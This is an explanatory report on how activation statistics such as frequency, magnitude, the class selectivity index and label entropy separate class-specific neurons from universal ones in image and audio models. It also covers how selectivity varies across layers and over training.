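# Universal and class-specific neurons in image models, and how activation statistics tell them apart

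## What are class-specific and universal neurons?

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and turns it into a label, such as "lemon", or into a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. It does this through layers of small computing units called neurons. One way to find out how such a model works is to check which pictures make a given neuron respond. Class-specific neurons respond strongly to pictures of one kind of thing and hardly at all to anything else, while universal neurons respond strongly to pictures of many different kinds of things. A neuron can be universal for several unrelated reasons, and statistics about how often and how strongly it responds are not always enough to tell which reason applies.

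### Neurons and feature maps

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, which is positive, so ReLU keeps it as the activation. A second neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3, so its activation is zero. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a particular neuron should respond to.

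In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a neuron is a small filter that slides over the image and computes its weighted sum at every position. Each neuron produces a grid of numbers per picture, called the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains that each neuron in InceptionV1 runs hundreds of times per picture, once for each overlapping patch. InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is an image classifier from 2014 and one of the most closely studied. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the filter a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in the grid. In this report, each channel counts as one neuron.

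Comparing a neuron's activations with labels requires reducing its feature map, a grid of activations, to one number per picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged the feature map over all its positions. The other common choice is to take the maximum, which can give a very different result. In a map with 14 × 14 = 196 positions, a neuron with an activation of 9.8 at one position and zero everywhere else has a mean of 0.05, the same as a neuron with an activation of 0.05 at every position. The maximum distinguishes them (9.8 versus 0.05), but a single stray high activation can then make a neuron appear to respond strongly to a picture.

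A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the picture into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. One version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, has a 14 × 14 grid of patches, an extra "class token" that gathers information about the whole picture, and 12 layers, according to *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each patch separately. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one channel of the MLP, measured after the nonlinear function. By that definition, the vision models in the study have roughly 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Each neuron again has one value per patch, and taking the mean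 or maximum reduces these values to one number.

### Labels and top-activating images

A "class" is a label that people have attached to a picture. Much of the research uses ImageNet, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its competition version. That version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Every image has exactly one label, and no class contains another.

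Two properties of these labels matter when sorting neurons. Some classes are very narrow, such as the 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes. Each label also describes only part of the image. In the average class, the labelled object takes up 35.8% of the image area. Most of the rest, such as grass, sky or a hand, has no label, although the neurons process it too.

The usual first step in understanding a neuron is to look at its top-activating images. For the MLP neurons of CLIP, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ranks all images by a neuron's activation, keeps the k highest, and counts how often each visual feature occurs among them. Counting is easy there because the images are 500 synthetic pictures of simple shapes with known content. With photographs, someone has to judge the features by eye or rely on the class labels.

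Top-activating images show only the upper end of a neuron's range. If a neuron's top nine images out of a million all show cats, it may still activate fairly strongly on thousands of images of something else. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, therefore looked at moderate activations as well when they studied curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. The strongest activations came from curves in the expected orientation, and the moderate ones came from less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. This is reassuring because the neurons were responding to curves at both levels of activation.

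### One class or many

A class-specific neuron is one whose strong activations come almost entirely from images of one class. Meta AI (2020) gives the stock example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats but not for others. Such neurons are easy to recognise. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), the image crops associated with highly class-selective neurons visibly belong to the same class.

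A universal neuron activates strongly across many classes of one model's input, whatever the reason. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) gives an example from GoogLeNet. At an intermediate layer, the four neurons most relevant to the class "strawberry" respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular outline. None of these features is unique to strawberries (fire engines are also red, and toads also have bumps), so identifying a strawberry takes the combination.

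No agreed cut-off separates the two groups. Researchers have to choose thresholds for "strongly" and "many", and most neurons fall between the extremes. How a neuron is classified also depends on how finely the dataset divides its classes. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. A person would say it detects one kind of thing, but ImageNet divides dogs into 120 classes, so the neuron looks universal if we count the classes it responds to.

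### Why a neuron responds to many classes

The most useful kind of universal neuron detects one visual property that many classes share. Examples are the red-object neuron and the curve detectors, which respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, whatever the curve belongs to. Few claims about what a neuron detects have evidence as strong as that for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues tested them on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Plain backgrounds are another candidate for a shared property, because much of a typical ImageNet picture is not the labelled object.

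A polysemantic neuron also responds to many classes, but to several unrelated things within them. For example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate items.

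One possible explanation for why training produces such a neuron is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several of them. Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and that the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

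Neurons may come to respond to unrelated inputs even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's answer with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three answers for the other inputs. Its average cross-entropy loss (the usual penalty for uncertain or wrong predictions) is then ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two answers, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even if A and B have nothing in common. The argument concerns language models, but image classifiers normally train on the same loss.

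A neuron that is active on nearly every image is universal in the most literal sense, but it carries little information about any particular one. High activation frequency alone does not prove that a neuron is of this kind. Lim and colleagues note that a very frequently active unit among those they extracted from CLIP may represent a common concept or may just be noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related effect in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. A single direction, meaning one fixed combination of all the numbers that describe a patch, accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the model's patch activations. Adding "registers", spare tokens that do not correspond to any patch, cut that share to about 4%. This suggests that something other than picture content can dominate a layer's activations, but it does not demonstrate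 an always-active neuron, because a direction is not a single neuron and large variance does not imply constant activity.

These neurons can all have the same statistics, with frequent activation spread over many labels, but they differ greatly in how useful they are for interpreting the model. If a neuron detects a shared property, a description of that property carries over to new pictures. Feucht and Bau cite a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. Knowing that the unit detects snow helps explain how the model recognises ski resorts and where it might go wrong. Polysemantic neurons are harder to use. Someone who treated 4e:55 as a cat detector would get false alarms from traffic. These neurons also make it harder to trace a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings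 feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. An interpreter can learn almost nothing from an always-active neuron, even if its average activation is high.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The literature also uses "universal" in another sense. In the glossary of Olah and colleagues, a universal feature is one that reliably forms across different models and tasks. Dravid and colleagues use "universality" in the same way for what they call Rosetta Neurons, whose activation patterns match between independently trained models. A neuron that is universal in this sense may respond to one class or many. For example, a cat neuron that appeared in every network would be universal across models and class-specific within each of them. From here on, "universal" means universal across the classes of one model unless stated otherwise, and a neuron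 that reappears in other models is called a recurring neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons are the main reason why researchers began to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a layer stores more properties than it has neurons, each property may correspond to a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and no single neuron will show it cleanly. An SAE is a small network, trained separately on a layer's activations, that is meant to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*ᵢ(*x*), with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from learned directions *d*ᵢ and a constant *b*:

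$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty proportional to the total feature activation. Without the penalty, a network with so many features could copy its input in many ways, and in most of them the features would mix unrelated things as much as the original neurons do. The penalty favours solutions in which only a few features are active at once, and the hope is that each feature stands for one thing. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a small language model, using from 512 features, as many as the layer had neurons, to 131,072. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to images, rewriting the 768 numbers for each image patch as 8,192 features.

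Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help separate concepts in image models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares top-activating images and finds that CLIP's own units are polysemantic, while SAE features pick out attributes such as blond hair or a land or water background. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such features are. Good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. On DINOv2, the SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but they missed about 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

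An SAE feature, like a neuron, has an activation on every image, so it can also respond to one class or many. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two features of an SAE for CLIP on bird photographs sorted by species. Feature 511 is active on 29 of 30 western gulls and 27 of 30 California gulls, and on almost no warblers or hummingbirds. Feature 3067, which they describe as a white throat with a darker eye region, is active on 18 of 30 ringed kingfishers, 7 of 30 scissor-tailed flycatchers and 4 of 30 Laysan albatrosses. They call 511 class-specific and 3067 a property shared across categories.

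Feature 511 is active on at least 70% of the pictures in ten classes, including mallards and least terns, so it is specific to a group of similar-looking birds rather than to one class. Four of the five classes on which feature 3067 is most often active are kingfishers. Feature 511 is broader than 3067 when measured by the number of classes in which each is active on most of the pictures.

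## Which statistics separate the two kinds?

Researchers sort neurons by how often they are active, how strongly, and how evenly their activity spreads over the class labels. No single number separates the two kinds, as four invented neurons illustrate. Suppose a dataset has 10 classes of 100 images each, and each neuron has one activation per image, which is zero except on the images listed here.

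- Neuron A is active on 90 images of one class at strength 8, and on 10 images from other classes at strength 1. Each of the other nine classes contains one or two of those ten images.
- Neuron B is active on 30 images of every class at strength 4.
- Neuron C is active on every image at strength 0.5.
- Neuron D is active on 90 images of each of two classes at strength 8.

A is class-specific. B is universal, C is always active, and D falls in between, since it serves two classes out of ten.

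### How often and how strongly a neuron is active

Activation frequency is the share of images on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, use it to describe SAE features in a system that predicts when CLIP will misclassify an image. For feature *m* and a set of images *X*, their formula is

$$s_m = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\{\bar h_{m,x} > 0\}$$

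Here *h̄* is the feature's activation averaged over all patches of an image, and the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The frequency is 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B, 1 for C and 0.18 for D.

This statistic measures the fraction of images that activate a neuron and ignores both activation strength and labels, so C gets the highest possible score for a faint, constant activation. The scores also depend on the threshold. If we raise the threshold from 0 to 2, A drops slightly to 0.09, B and D don't change, and C falls from 1 to 0. Averaging over patches makes a threshold of zero especially lenient, because a single patch with a positive activation is enough for the whole image to count.

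Activation frequency also depends on the number of classes. A neuron that is active on every image of one class and on nothing else has a frequency of 0.1 in this example, but only 0.001 on a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes. A cut-off chosen for one dataset therefore doesn't suit another with a different number of classes. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of language models, calls a feature "dense" if its activation frequency is above 0.1. D is dense by that standard here, but it wouldn't be if it responded to two classes out of 1,000, because its frequency would be 0.0018.

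Ma and colleagues say that low-frequency features usually represent class-specific concepts. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but high-frequency features can be class-specific too. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found both universal and class-specific features among the most frequently active features of an SAE, including one that was strongly active only on streetcars.

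Activation magnitude is the mean activation over the images on which the neuron is active. If *X*ₐ is the set of those images, then

$$v_m = \frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{x \in X_a} \bar h_{m,x}$$

The magnitude for A is (90 × 8 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 7.3. For B it is 4, for C 0.5 and for D 8. Magnitude does not depend on labels or frequency, so a neuron that was active on a single image at strength 8 would have the same magnitude as D.

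Lim and colleagues and Ma and colleagues treat a high magnitude as a sign that a feature represents something meaningful, but the evidence for this is modest. Ma and colleagues ranked the 49,152 features of an ordinary SAE by magnitude and had people check whether each feature's top images shared a concept consistent with one class. The pass rate was 18.6% in the top 5% of features and 23.8% in the top 1%, so it rose with magnitude, but most of the strongest features still failed. Because passing required a class-consistent concept, a feature that cleanly detected a colour across many classes would also have failed.

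Magnitude also depends on how a neuron's weights are scaled, at least for ordinary ReLU neurons. If we multiply C's incoming weights and bias by 16 and divide its outgoing weights by 16, C's activation strength rises from 0.5 to 8, but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A low magnitude is therefore only a hint that a neuron is unimportant.

### Comparing class averages

Frequency and magnitude don't use the labels at all. The simplest statistic that does is the class-conditional mean, which is the neuron's average activation over all images of one class, including those on which it is inactive. For class *c* with *n*<sub>c</sub> images,

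$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c} a(x)$$

where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x*. A has a mean of 7.2 on its own class and about 0.01 on the rest. B has a mean of 1.2 on every class, and C has 0.5 on every class. D has 7.2 on two classes and zero on eight. The average hides how a neuron arrived at it: 90 images at strength 8 and 100 images at strength 7.2 give the same mean.

Morcos and colleagues turned these means into a single number, the class selectivity index, which they modelled on similar indices in neuroscience:

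$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The term *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the highest class-conditional mean activation, and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> is the mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 1 if the neuron is active for only one class, and 0 if its mean activation is the same for every class.

For A, the index is (7.2 − 0.011) / (7.2 + 0.011), or 0.997. For B and C, it is 0. For D, one of the other nine classes has a mean of 7.2 and the remaining eight have means of zero, so the nine average 0.8. The index is then (7.2 − 0.8) / (7.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. This high score makes D look class-specific, although it responds equally strongly to two classes.

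D does well because the index averages over all the other classes, which lets the eight silent classes dilute the second active one. The effect grows with the number of classes. If a neuron responds equally to *k* classes out of *C* and to nothing else, the index simplifies to

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

Selectivity scores aren't directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. A score of 0.8 means two active classes in a dataset with 10 classes, but 112 in ImageNet, which has 1,000. A neuron that responded equally to all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds would score 0.79, almost the same as D.

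A dead neuron, which is never active, would give 0 divided by 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a tiny constant (10⁻⁷) to the denominator, so a dead neuron scores 0, the same as B and C. The paper also measures activations after the nonlinear function. With ReLU, this means no activation is negative, which keeps the index between 0 and 1. With negative activations, the index could fall outside that range. For example, a neuron with a mean of 0.2 on its best class and −0.1 on the others would score 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.

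Leavitt and Morcos note that class selectivity can be measured in many other ways. They chose this measure partly because it is differentiable, so they could include it in a network's training objective and directly raise or lower selectivity.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. In the example, A carries 0.27 and D carries 0.41, out of the ln 10 = 2.30 needed to identify the class with certainty. D is more informative than A despite being less selective, because its activation helps identify images from two classes. B and C both carry zero.

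The two measures can also disagree in real networks, so a drop in selectivity does not have to mean that neurons have become less informative. Morcos and colleagues found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations during training, lowered the neurons' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class.

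### Counting classes

The selectivity index doesn't measure how many classes a neuron responds to, but these can be counted directly. For each SAE feature, Zhou and colleagues count the classes in which it is active at least once. They use the counts to choose training images for a classifier, weighting each feature by one divided by its count so that features found in nearly every class don't dominate the choice.

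D gets a count of 2, which is correct. But A gets a count of 10, the same as B and C, because its ten faint activations are spread across all the other classes. One stray activation adds as much to the count as ninety strong ones, and a class with a thousand images has many chances to produce one. Zhou and colleagues use an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero, which probably removes many of the faint ones. The raw count would be much less reliable on ordinary neurons.

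The class-counting index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* deals with stray activations by looking only at a neuron's top *N* images and weighting each one by its strength. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub> of image *j* is its activation divided by the neuron's highest activation on any image. The share of class *c* is then

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

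Next, let *M* be the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold *th*. The index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

It is 1 if a single class is enough to reach the threshold, and 0 if all *N* images are needed and each comes from a different class.

With *N* = 100, A's top images are the 90 strong ones, with a weight of 1 each, and the 10 weak ones, with a weight of 0.125 each. The main class has 90 / 91.25 = 98.6% of the total weight. That exceeds a threshold of 95%, so *M* is 1 and A gets a perfect score. Reaching a threshold of 100% takes all ten classes, so *M* is 10 and the score drops to 90 / 99 = 0.909.

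The experiments in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* use a threshold of 100%, but they also discard images whose activation is below 70% of the neuron's maximum. This removes A's ten weak images, which would otherwise lower its score, and brings the score back to 1. D, with two classes, scores 98 / 99 = 0.990. B and C each have many images tied for first place, and if the chosen hundred include all ten classes, both score 0.909.

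All four neurons score between 0.909 and 1. With ten classes and a hundred images, 0.909 is the lowest possible score, so the index is a poor choice for a small dataset. It works better on ImageNet, where a neuron's top 100 images could come from 100 different classes. Scores there spread over the whole range and are easy to interpret. A score of 0.6 means the top images come from about 40 classes, and 0.8 means about 20.

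### Label entropy

Label entropy measures how evenly a neuron's activation spreads over the classes. Lim and colleagues add up the activation for each label *c* to get sum<sub>c</sub>, divide by the total so that the values behave like probabilities, and compute the entropy:

$$p_c = \frac{\text{sum}_c}{\sum_{c'} \text{sum}_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy *H* is 0 if all the activation comes from one class, and ln *k* if it comes equally from *k* classes. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the equivalent number of equally active classes, which is usually easier to interpret.

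Over all 1,000 images, 720 of A's 730 units of activation come from one class. A's entropy is about 0.10, equivalent to 1.1 classes. D has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, equivalent to exactly two classes. B and C both have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, equivalent to ten classes.

| Neuron | Activation frequency | Activation magnitude | Selectivity index | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly one class | 0.10 | 7.3 | 0.997 | 0.10 |
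| B: 30% of every class | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| C: every image, weakly | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| D: two classes | 0.18 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Label entropy describes D better than the selectivity index does, since it gives the correct number of classes, but it doesn't distinguish B from C. When classes are equally large, both statistics depend only on the ratios between the class-conditional means. B has a mean of 1.2 on every class and C has a mean of 0.5 on every class, so all the ratios are 1 for both. Only frequency and magnitude show that B responds strongly to some images and not to others, while C responds almost equally to all images. This matters because B could be detecting something visible in 30% of the images of each class.

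The entropies in the table use every image, but researchers usually compute label entropy only on a feature's reference images, the ones that activate it most. Lim and colleagues weight these images by activation. Ma and colleagues take the top ten and count the percentage in each class. This takes little computation and ignores weak activations, so A's entropy drops to 0, but ten images are a small sample. If B's top ten were a random draw from the images it responds to, several would share a class by chance, and the entropy would average about 1.8 instead of 2.3. Ten images also can't show more than ten classes, so a neuron that responds to ten ImageNet classes and one that responds to all thousand can get the same score.

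Entropy values from different papers may be in different units. Ma and colleagues report an average label entropy of 2.598 for an ordinary SAE. With ten reference images, the maximum is 2.303 using natural logarithms and 3.32 using base 2, so they presumably used base 2. If so, 2.598 is equivalent to about six equally frequent classes.

Label entropy also treats all classes as equally different. A neuron that responds to ten breeds of dog gets the same score as one that responds to ten unrelated objects. Lim and colleagues try to separate these cases with the standard deviation of the label numbers. ImageNet's labels follow a hierarchy of word meanings, so related classes tend to have similar numbers. If D's two classes were numbers 3 and 4, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and if they were numbers 1 and 10, it would be 4.5. The entropy would be ln 2 in both cases. Lim and colleagues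 expect a dog feature to have high entropy but a low standard deviation, and a feature for the colour blue to score high on both. The standard deviation is a useful but rough clue, because the distance between two label numbers is not a real measure of how similar the classes look.

### Entropy without strength: an audio example

Another version of entropy leaves out strength and looks only at how often a neuron is active in each class. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used it to find class-specific neurons in a model of sound, adapting a method for finding language-specific neurons in language models. For each class, they take the share *P*<sub>c</sub> of recordings on which the neuron has a positive activation, rescale these shares to add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

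$$\tilde P_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}, \qquad H_P = -\sum_c \tilde P_c \ln \tilde P_c$$

B, C and D get the same values as before, since each has the same strength whenever it is active. A is active on 90% of its own class and on 1% or 2% of each of the others. Its entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.54, much closer to D's 0.69, because its ten weak activations now count as much as ten strong ones. The advantage is that a few extremely high activations can't dominate the result.

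A neuron can also have low entropy because it is almost never active. One that responded to a single recording would have an entropy of zero. Kawamura and colleagues therefore first removed the 5% of neurons with the least activity. They then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy for most datasets, and the lowest 2% for two datasets with about 50 classes each. From these they selected the top 5% by activation probability for a particular class.

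They applied this filter to a transformer with 36,864 neurons, trained on unlabelled audio to predict hidden parts of it. On eight datasets of speech, music and everyday sounds, the filter found class-specific neurons for nearly every class. In a model of the same design trained on labelled sounds, it found them for 87% of the classes on average, and for only 49% on a dataset that sorted speakers by gender and nationality. The model trained without labels also had about twice as many class-specific neurons per class (102 against 55). These numbers don't show how specific the neurons are in absolute terms, because a filter based on percentiles always selects the lowest-scoring neurons, however high their entropy.

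Some of the selected neurons look more like D than like A, because they seem to respond to a property of the sound rather than to the labelled class itself. The filter assigned 26 neurons to both classical music and jazz, and 22 to both angry and happy speech. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that anger and happiness overlap because both involve high arousal in the voice. They also found that the train neurons from one dataset overlapped more with another dataset's wind neurons than with its train neurons, perhaps because the train recordings contain wind noise.

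Setting the neurons' activations to zero tests whether they matter to classification. Removing the 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two classes, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. For music, removing the 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, while removing random neurons changed nothing. The music result confirms that the selected neurons have an effect, but not that each one simply supports the classes it responds to.

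### Plotting frequency against magnitude

Frequency and magnitude separate B from C, and label entropy separates A from D, so it makes sense to look at all three together. Lim and colleagues do this with a scatter plot in which each dot is one SAE feature. The horizontal axis shows the feature's activation frequency and the vertical axis shows its activation magnitude, both as base-10 logarithms. The colour shows its label entropy. The same plot works for ordinary neurons.

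A would be at (−1.0, 0.86) and D at (−0.74, 0.90), so they are close together but have different colours. B and C have the same colour, though B is at (−0.52, 0.60) and C is much lower, at (0, −0.30).

Class-specific neurons should be high up, with low entropy, and no further right than the size of one class allows, unless they are also weakly active for other classes. This limit is −1 in the ten-class example and about −3 on ImageNet. A neuron at −3 can still be well to the right of many other features, since some respond to only a handful of images. High entropy at the same position suggests a rare property that occurs in many classes, such as a word printed on different kinds of objects. Lim and colleagues found a feature that detects the text "MILK".

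Neurons in the lower left are rarely active, and only weakly when they are. Many are probably noise. Lim and colleagues found that many high-entropy features in this region had no recognisable meaning. Low entropy is also weak evidence that a neuron here is meaningful, because if it responds to only two or three images, they can easily come from the same class by chance.

Always-active neurons like C appear at the far right. They will often be near the bottom too, but the rescaling argument shows that they don't have to be, so a frequency close to 1 is the better sign. Their colour depends on which images are used to compute the entropy. Over all images, C has the maximum entropy. But if only the top ten images are used, a neuron that is active on everything and slightly stronger on one class may have the colour of a class-specific neuron, because all ten images may come from that class.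 A low entropy at a very high frequency is therefore a reason to look at the weaker activations too.

Shared-property neurons like B should appear in the upper right, with high entropy. Lim and colleagues found more interpretable features there than in the lower left, and the high-entropy ones in the upper right tended to represent a style shared by the reference images. But polysemantic neurons can have the same position and colour, so someone has to look at the images to tell the two apart.

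## How are the two kinds distributed across layers and over training?

Most class-specific neurons are in the last layers of an image model. Most neurons in the early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which occur in many classes. The counts based on class labels come from studies of convolutional networks between 2017 and 2023. Studies of vision transformers from 2025 and 2026 find a similar progression, but they mostly measure it with visual properties or words instead of class labels.

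### Counts by layer in convolutional networks

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) provides the most direct counts. It is the source of the class-counting index described above and uses at most 100 top images per neuron. The network is VGG-M, a 2014 ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 neurons.

Class-selective neurons were essentially absent from the first two layers. In the third layer, about 5% of the neurons were fairly selective, and a few scored close to 1. In the fifth layer, which is the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons had top images from fewer than 40 classes, and about 20% from fewer than 20, so a typical neuron in this layer responds to a few dozen of the 1,000 classes. The true number of classes is probably higher, because the index ignores weaker activations and can't count more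 than 100 classes.

The trend had exceptions, such as a second-layer neuron selective for digital clocks. Neurons in that layer take input from a patch of only 27 × 27 pixels, compared with 139 × 139 in the fifth. The neuron may well detect a small pattern common on digital clocks, such as the bars that make up the digits.

Colour selectivity showed the opposite trend, falling from about 40% of neurons in the first layer and 30% in the second to around 20% in the deeper layers. The two kinds of selectivity can occur in the same neuron, as in a fourth-layer neuron that responds to red mushrooms.

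In a second 2017 study, *On the Selective and Invariant Representation of DCNN for High-Resolution Remote Sensing*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, on satellite and aerial pictures in 35 categories, such as aeroplanes, highways and bare land. They then recorded which neurons were active on each of about 18,200 pictures.

| Layer | Neurons active on a typical picture | Pictures that activate a typical neuron | Share of all pictures |
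|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6,500 | 36% |
| 2 | 70 | 5,500 | 30% |
| 3 | 120 | 5,500 | 30% |
| 4 | 120 | 6,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 60 | 4,000 | 22% |

Chen and colleagues' study doesn't show that any layer has a fixed set of neurons that respond to most images, although they describe the first column of counts as the number of such neurons. In the first layer, about 94% of the images each activated roughly 30 neurons, but not the same 30 every time.

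The second column of counts is more useful for judging how broadly neurons respond. A typical neuron in the fifth layer was active on about 4,000 pictures, while an average category had about 520. Even if the neuron responded to every picture in its preferred categories, it would take about eight categories to reach 4,000. By this measure, typical neurons are fairly broad in every layer and only slightly narrower in the last one.

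The threshold partly explains why the layers look so similar. Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its response was above its layer's average, which they calculated separately for each category. In nearly any layer, selective or not, some neurons will be above that average and others below it.

Some first-layer neurons also distinguished categories reliably. Neuron 35 was consistently active on aeroplanes and bare land but not on streams, and neuron 55 did the reverse. First-layer neurons in AlexNet take input from patches of only 11 × 11 pixels, too small to contain a recognisable aeroplane, so these two probably respond to a colour or texture. A neuron's activity can therefore distinguish some classes without being specific to any of them.

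### The rise and fall of selectivity during training

These counts describe fully trained networks, so they can't show when the neurons became selective. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, as it learned to classify ImageNet. They wanted to explain why networks in earlier work developed class-selective neurons even in their early and middle layers, although removing many of these neurons after training reduced accuracy only slightly.

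Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of the network for 90 epochs, or full passes through the training images. After each epoch, they computed the class selectivity index of every neuron on the validation images. They grouped the layers into four modules, numbered 4 to 7 from early to late.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, and the rise was visible after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the way through that epoch. Selectivity then fell quickly over the next few epochs and slowly levelled off in modules 4, 5 and 6, but stayed high in module 7.

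The average index settled at about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. A neuron with an index of 0.7 has a mean activation 5.7 times as high on its best class as on the other classes. The ratio is 2.3 for an index of 0.4 and 1.5 for an index of 0.2.

An index of 0.2 can arise by chance. Each class mean is calculated from only 50 validation images, so it has some sampling error. If a neuron's activation is unrelated to class and its standard deviation across images equals its mean, the highest of the 1,000 class means will be about 1.5 times the overall mean, which gives an index of about 0.2. Some of the remaining selectivity in the early modules may therefore be noise.

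Selectivity didn't increase steadily with depth. Within modules 6 and 7, later layers were more selective than earlier ones, but in module 4 the earlier layers were more selective. Selectivity settled at similar values in smaller versions of the network, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but only their modules 6 and 7 showed the early rise.

### Do networks need early selectivity?

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons mattered by setting neurons to zero in stages, starting with the most selective, and comparing the results with zeroing neurons in random order. They rescaled accuracy to a range of 0 to 100 at each epoch, because a network that has barely started training has little accuracy to lose.

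In modules 4 and 6, removing the selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, while random removal did about the same damage throughout. The trend was less clear in module 5. But in all three modules, random removal did more damage than removing the selective neurons, even in the early epochs. Module 7 was the only module where the network depended more on its selective neurons than on randomly chosen ones.

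Removing neurons shows what a network uses at a given moment, but not whether it had to develop those neurons in the first place. For that, the team used a penalty from Leavitt and Morcos, who had reduced selectivity in a small network by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. It adds the average selectivity index to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

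A negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Ranadive and colleagues set *α* to −20 and applied the penalty only to modules 4, 5 and 6, leaving out the last module because it needs class information to classify images.

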